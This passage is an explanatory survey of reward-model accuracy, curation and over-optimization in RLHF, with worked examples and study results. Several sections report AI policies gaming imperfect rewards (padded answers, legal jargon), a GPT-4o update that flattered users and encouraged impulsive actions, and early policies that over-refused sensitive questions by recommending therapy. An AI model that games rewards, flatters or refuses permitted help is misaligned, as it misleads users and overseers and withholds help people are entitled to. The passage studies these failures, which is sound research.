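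Their method has two stages. In the first, people label a small set of pairs, and language models label a larger one after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The researchers train a reward model on the machine labels and test it on the human ones. They then look for new pairs that resemble its mistakes. If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of p, the number of similar pairs they retrieve is

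$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The method adds eight similar pairs for each wrongly ranked pair, and one for each pair ranked correctly with a probability of 0.9. Eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over about nine months.

The second stage needs no new human labels. The researchers train another reward model only on pairs that people have checked. They keep a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agrees with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language model judges. In total, they keep 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

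The researchers tested the method on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and end of the first stage.

| Training pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
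| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Training on another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the reward model's performance above its starting level, whereas curated pairs produced their largest gains in that stage.

Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, perhaps because the guided filter was better at finding mislabeled pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two reward models in the second stage, but only 60% of those made by a pair of older Skywork models.

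The gain was larger when annotators had search and code tools, which suggests that the quality of the human labels also mattered. Each procedure in that comparison used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain without notes or tools may be due to chance.

The best training labels also depend on what the reward model is supposed to predict. Among the public datasets, training on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the highest accuracy on PPE's human votes, at 69.4%, but only 58.4% on RM-Bench. Training on HelpSteer3, which uses hired annotators, gave 65.5% on PPE and 70.4% on RM-Bench. The Arena data may do better on PPE partly because both use the same kind of voters, and worse on RM-Bench partly because those voters like long, formatted answers.

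### The starting model

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to separate the effects of preference data from those of the starting model. They used two datasets, the Tulu project's 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o and Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 curated pairs. The table averages their best results on RewardBench 2 for five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: three versions of Tulu 3, one of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen 2.5. The last column gives the lowest and highest averages for a single starting model over the three data options.

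| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Range between starting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8% | 61.9% | 74.8% | 68.1% to 70.7% |
| Focus | 73.7% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 80.3% to 86.4% |
| Safety | 81.9% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% to 89.4% |
| Precise instructions | 36.1% | 37.1% | 41.3% | 36.1% to 42.5% |
| Math | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.1% | 60.3% to 69.2% |

Factuality scores depended mostly on the training data, and math scores on the starting model. Reward models built on Qwen had the highest average math score, and the best of them scored 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama. Qwen's advantage seems to come from its pretraining, because reward models built on the base models, before any instruction training, scored 68.3% with Qwen and 61.2% with Llama.

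The data still had some influence on math. With Tulu data alone, Qwen scored 64.5% and Llama 63.9%, so Qwen's ability made little difference until Skywork data was included. But the math test is so small that gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

With both datasets, using a Llama starting model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised the average from 72.8% to 76.1%. Instruction training made a bigger difference: starting from the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter model instead of the base model raised the average from 64.9% to 72.8%.

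The starting model can also bias a reward model. Malik and colleagues scored responses by eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked responses from their own starting model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same family, so this bias could affect many of the scores given during training.

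### Skywork's Llama and Qwen versions

Differences between starting models may also explain why Skywork's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model scores much higher than its Qwen-based one. Liu and colleagues also trained versions based on Google's Gemma 2. The table compares average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 77.1 (3B) | 85.8 (8B) |
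| Gemma 2 | 74.0 (2B) | 82.8 (9B) |
| Qwen3 | 77.8 (4B) | 79.3 (8B) |

Llama has no advantage among the smaller models, and Gemma improves with size about as much as Llama does. The Qwen model may therefore be unusually weak for its size, rather than the Llama model unusually strong. Malik and colleagues also found gaps of this size in their experiments, where Llama led Qwen by about 6 points after training on either dataset alone but trailed by half a point after training on both.

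Leaked test items could produce a similar pattern if some models memorize them more easily than others. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words, had a language model check the matches, and found no further contamination.

The developers ran this check themselves, and it makes word-for-word leakage an unlikely explanation. It can't rule out reworded test questions in the reward model's training data, or test questions in the data Llama was trained on earlier.

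The Llama version also did well on human judgments that the team kept internal, which are less likely to have leaked. It agreed with people on 81.2% of these pairs, compared with 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen version and 74.3% for GPT-4o. But the same team built this test, so its labels may reflect the same guidelines as the training data.

### Accuracy on better responses

Anthropic's researchers attributed their reward models' lower accuracy on high-scoring pairs to harder distinctions, scarcer data and closer scores. Results from their final reward model, trained on comparisons from every stage of the project, help separate these explanations.

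| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, chosen by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

A shortage of data can't easily explain the drop from 74% to 70%, because the project had collected more comparisons of the second kind than of the first. A shortage may have contributed to the drop from 70% to 67%. Both drops could also have happened because the two scores in each pair were closer together. If every pair had the same score gap and the model were perfectly calibrated, accuracies of 74% and 67% would correspond to gaps of 1.05 and 0.71, so the gap would only have to shrink by about a third.

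Collecting new comparisons was still worthwhile. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the original language model and another on 44,000 drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Meta also collected new comparisons from its latest chat models because it found that reward model accuracy could fall quickly without them.

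### Reward models that diverge on new responses

A reward model's accuracy on held-out data can't show which way it will err on unfamiliar responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, they then trained each copy five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models per size.

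On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different original seeds each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half of the time. Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed much more often than chance. Some of their different choices may also have been equally good.

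Eisenstein and colleagues found that the responses that one reward model scored highest got much lower scores from reward models pretrained with a different random seed. Some drop is inevitable, because choosing the highest-scoring responses tends to select ones that the model overrates. The drop was smaller between models that shared a pretraining seed, which suggests that they also shared some errors. The models' rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the policy could move far from its starting point.

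Other errors were common to every model in a group. In one example, all of them gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Averaging reward models can't correct an error they all make, and training with a different seed probably won't prevent it if the preference data caused it.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited data from the original policy may not be enough to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. If the model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses it sees, and a different approximation may be best for the new policy's responses. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a simple reward model can learn only that longer is always better or that shorter is always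 better. Trained on answers of 50 to 200 words, it learns that longer is better. More answers in that range wouldn't change this, and the model would wrongly favor longer answers once the policy starts writing 500 words.

One remedy is to keep adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduces DIAL, which does this. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate test.

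A fixed reward can also remain accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge calibrated to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and took its reward from that estimate. The paper compared these probabilities with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy never gained by exploiting overrated answers. However, the run was short, and human preferences have no comparable answer key for calibration.

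### What each kind of change can fix

Better labels are the most promising fix when the reward model has learned to give high scores to the wrong things, such as length or an answer to a slightly different question. They also help with factual errors if annotators check the facts. Adding more pairs without improving the labels does little for either problem.

A stronger starting model helps when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as in difficult math or science. Training on preference data can make the reward model give correctness more weight, but a few thousand comparisons can't supply the missing subject knowledge. Labels and starting models therefore often have to improve together, as Qwen's math results suggest.

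New preference comparisons address the reward model's errors on responses that the policy has only recently learned to write. But two good responses remain just as hard to tell apart, so measured accuracy can fall even as the reward model becomes more useful for training.

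## Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against the reward model

Developers use accuracy to choose reward models because a more accurate one should pick better responses and train a better policy. But two equally accurate reward models can lead to very different results if one makes scattered errors and the other always overrates the same kind of response.

### Two reward models with 80% accuracy

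Suppose a language model answers a question correctly half of the time, and a reward model gives every correct answer a score of 1. Plainly wrong answers make up 40% of all responses and score 0. Wrong answers padded with impressive detail make up the remaining 10% and score 2. Since four out of five wrong answers score 0, the reward model ranks 80% of correct-versus-wrong pairs correctly.

A noisy reward model is also 80% accurate, but its errors come from independent, normally distributed noise in each score. Correct answers score 1.19 standard deviations higher than wrong ones on average, which produces the 80% pairwise accuracy.

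In best-of-N sampling, the padding-prone model picks a correct answer only if the N responses include at least one correct answer and no padded one:

$$P(\text{correct answer picked}) = 0.9^N - 0.4^N$$

| Responses sampled (N) | Padding-prone model picks a correct answer | Average score of its pick | Noisy model picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 1.03 | 65% |
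| 4 | 63% | 1.32 | 77% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 1.81 | 90% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 95% |

With two responses, the two models get identical results, because pairwise accuracy measures how often a model chooses correctly between two responses. With 16, the noisy model is right nine times in ten, but the padding-prone model is right less than one time in five, because 16 samples usually include a padded answer. The padding-prone model's picks improve until N reaches 3 and then get worse, while the average score it gives them keeps rising, which is a simple case of over-optimization.

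Higher accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If only 1% of responses were padded and 49% were plainly wrong, the reward model that scores padded answers highest would be 98% accurate. It would still pick a padded answer 15% of the time when choosing among 16 responses, and 47% of the time when choosing among 64.

### Best-of-N sampling in practice

Real reward models seem to make fewer errors of this damaging kind, at least when choosing among 16 responses. Malik and colleagues had a version of Tulu 3 write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which covered math, coding, factual questions and other skills. They then had each of 113 reward models choose the best response to each prompt, and calculated the test scores those choices would have earned. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on *REWARDBENCH 2*. Factuality was the most predictive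 section of the benchmark, and the math section was especially good at predicting results on math and coding. However, the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Accuracy may be less useful for choosing among several good models.

Over-optimization appears on some tasks. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose from up to 32 responses, and found that many models chose worse programs as the number of responses grew on MBPP-Plus, a benchmark of short Python programs. Several of these models had ranked about half or fewer of the program pairs correctly, so more responses gave them more chances to choose a faulty program.

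Average accuracy can also hide individual problems on which a reward model ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) sampled 512 responses to each problem and calculated pairwise accuracy separately for each problem with at least one correct response.

| Task | Problems | Average accuracy | Problems with accuracy above 50% |
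|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 83 | 86.5% | 96% |
| Competition math | 27 | 59.7% | 70% |

On about eight of the 27 math problems, the reward model did no better than chance, and on a quarter of the 27 its accuracy was below about 44%. Some of these figures may rest on very few correct answers, which would make them imprecise. On a problem where wrong answers really tend to score higher than correct ones, sampling more responses will usually make the final choice worse.

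When a reliable check exists, Dughmi and colleagues recommend using the reward model only to decide which answers to check first. Even when the best budget for each problem was chosen in hindsight, this method required checking an average of 46 math answers, compared with 9 programs. The difference also depends on how often each language model produced a correct answer.

### Policies trained with different reward models

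Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model, to see how the choice of reward model affects training.

The researchers had the starting model write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They trained each copy on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favor the preferred responses in a fixed set of pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

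| Reward model used | Accuracy on PPE's verified answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
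| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The scores have margins of error of about 10 points. The best policy leads the starting model by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of direct comparisons between them. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement in the policies trained with them.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.77. But there were only nine policies, so the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy on verified answers, shown in the table, has a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena scores, or about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

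A reward model's ability to rank whole language models barely predicted how well the policy trained with it performed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had closely reproduced the human ranking of 20 language models, but the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model. RewardBench rankings were negatively correlated with the trained policies' performance. The researchers had selected popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the remaining differences in score may have reflected little difference in quality.

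Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The padding example shows how this could happen, but nine policies are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.77.

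DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so the policy has less chance to produce new responses that the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new responses from the policy throughout training. They trained the same version of Tulu 3 with each of 17 reward models and measured each resulting model's average score on nine tests.

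The starting policy averaged 54.1. Reward models that scored poorly on *REWARDBENCH 2* tended to produce weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these results don't show whether a policy improved and then declined.

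Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. This happened even with reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own starting model, rather than use the finished reward model.

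### Why the spread of scores matters

Training may also change a policy very little if the reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average and less likely when it scores below. If the policy's usual responses all score between 0.50 and 0.51, they are all too close to the average for their probabilities to change much.

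Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses, y and y′, from the same policy:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time. They also proved, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model succeeds if it scores one good response much higher than all the others, even if it ranks the others badly.

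To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several other reward models. Some of these reward models were trained on the policy's own responses and others on responses from different language models. The researchers made one artificial reward model by keeping ArmoRM's ranking but shrinking the differences between scores. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, so the variances below reflect how well each model separates this policy's responses.

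| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one imperfect reward model did better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. The negative correlation depends partly on including the artificial model, which is unlike anything a developer would normally train.

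Accuracy became more important as training continued. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall. At any given level of true reward, policies trained with accurate models had also drifted less from their starting point. Accuracy on other language models' responses poorly predicted the result of training, because reward models that were accurate on those responses but inaccurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

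Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increases in its own score, but not in the true reward. The dependence on the policy could help explain why reward models with high benchmark scores failed to improve Tulu 3, although Malik and colleagues didn't test that explanation. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

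Ordinary accuracy also treats every ranking error as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on training:

- An error usually does no harm if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response less likely anyway. Swapping two poor responses is an example.
- An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect at first. In their proof, however, the longer training lasts, the rarer the response must be, and the limit shrinks exponentially.
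- An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes often. With accurate scores, training may make that response more common and then stall before the policy finds a better one.
- An error is harmful if it gives a poor response a high score. Even a moderately inflated score can slow progress.

Versions of accuracy that account for these differences were usually better predictors of training results for Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies. The correlations were still sometimes weak, so Shang and colleagues don't consider reward model evaluation solved.

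### Over-optimization during training

The padding example also works for reinforcement learning. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its response probabilities move away from their starting values. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the policy π that achieves the best total multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

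$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

| Penalty weight λ | Padding-prone model: correct answers | Padding-prone model: padded answers | Noisy model: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 57% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 97% | 99.7% |

Noise cancels out over many possible responses because it raises the scores of correct and wrong answers equally often, but a preference for padding doesn't. With a penalty weight of 1, the reward model that favors padding still improves the policy slightly, but with weaker penalties it makes the policy worse than before training. A developer who knows only that both reward models are 80% accurate can't tell which penalty is safe.

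Experiments show a similar rise and fall. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained policies on a separate, imperfect one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Later work found the same pattern in methods such as DPO that don't use a separate reward model, so a fixed dataset doesn't prevent over-optimization.

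In 2022, Anthropic's researchers had also seen reward rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. They suggested that this happens because, for small changes to a policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

To detect over-optimization without constantly collecting new votes, the researchers divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained a policy on scores from one model (the train reward model) and evaluated it with the other (the test reward model). The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the train model's score rose above the test model's. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimization than smaller ones.

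A gap between the two scores is good evidence of over-optimization, but the policy may not be improving even if there is no gap. Both halves of the training data came from the same crowdworkers, so both models could have learned the same bias. For example, if both overrated padded answers, both scores would rise as the policy padded more. Crowdworkers' direct comparisons of the policies showed that training had improved them considerably, but not by the amount the reward model predicted.

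A policy can also be over-optimized for one quality and undertrained for another. Some of Anthropic's early policies answered almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were well within it. Refusals are easy to learn and score well for harmlessness, so the researchers trained on more prompts that called for help, which partly corrected the problem.

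*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case in legal reasoning. The reward came from a formula that favored surface features, such as citations and legal jargon, rather than from a trained reward model. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, it rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. This shows that a reward can rise steadily without the true reward improving. Because the formula was designed to measure the wrong things, the result doesn't show how often trained reward models fail this badly.

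### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, which can also be checked for systematic errors. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B, a generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The last column shows how often a correct verdict came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation.

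| Test | Model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| *REWARDBENCH 2*, as pairs | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| *REWARDBENCH 2*, as pairs | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% |
| PPE votes | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| PPE votes | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each model's judgments to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Unsound reasons may explain the difference, since a model that chooses the better response for its bullet points will also reward bullet points in a bad response. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size and training. In addition, the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote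 the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They trained two generative reward models from the same starting model and with the same procedure. One was rewarded for each correct verdict, while the other was rewarded for a correct verdict only to the extent that its reasons also matched those of human annotators. They then used each reward model to train a policy and tested the policies on Arena Hard v2, an automated benchmark.

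| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The 7-point gain on creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the 2-point gain on hard prompts is not. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of sound reasons from the effect of accuracy, because the reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate on other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, for example, it scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%.

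Changes during training are more informative. The two reward models earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, but the verdict-only model's reasons got worse, with the share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rising from 18% to 62%. In the model trained on reasons, that share fell to almost zero. Good reasons alone still don't guarantee sound scoring, because the model may reach its verdict in some other way and then write reasons to justify it.

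### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published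 no controlled experiment that isolates the cause.

A small change in how a reward weights its signals can reverse the ranking of a whole class of responses. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, but the rating signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points. The policy then gets more reward for flattery, even though both signals are as accurate as before.

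The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline tests of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged. Like a test reward model trained on the same crowdworkers' choices, it was poorly suited to detecting a bias it shared with the reward.

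Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when A/B results look good.

### Repeated errors and the policy

A single misranked pair has little effect on a policy, but reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores many thousands of times. If one response in ten were padded, as at the start of the worked example, a run as long as InstructGPT's 256,000 rounds would include about 25,600 wrong answers with the highest possible score. Unlike random errors, these would all push the policy toward padding. The policy would then produce more padded answers, so even more high scores would go to answers people don't want.

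These cases explain why a policy's behavior changes, but not what goal, if any, it learns. A policy might pad its answers out of habit, because it has learned that people like detail, or because it has learned to seek high scores. All three would look the same on the training prompts.
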